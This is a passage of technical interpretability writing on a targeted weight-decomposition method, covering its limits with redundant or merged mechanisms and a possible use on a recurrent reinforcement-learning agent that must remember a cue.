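Redundancy is a more serious problem, because the penalty may leave one of two equivalent mechanisms in $\Delta$. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model that had learned to copy a number twice, in two separate layers, and found signs of it in the CSS experiment. Narrow targets can also merge distinct mechanisms. For the two import phrases, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents in the smaller model, while the full decomposition has 1,708 active on the same text.

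Nobody seems to have decomposed an RL agent in this way, but the method would suit the memory agent in some respects. The target could be episodes in which the agent must remember the cue, and the ordinary data could be other navigation tasks. The extra network could estimate importance separately at each time step, so unlike a weight mask, it could distinguish weights that matter when the cue arrives from those that matter at the fork.

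Errors that build up in the recurrent state would make the adversary's job easier. The method would also have trouble separating mechanisms in the same layer that are active at every step, a limit that the developers mention in the discussion of their announcement. Holding the cue and avoiding the walls could be two such mechanisms, unless the training data include episodes that need only one of them.
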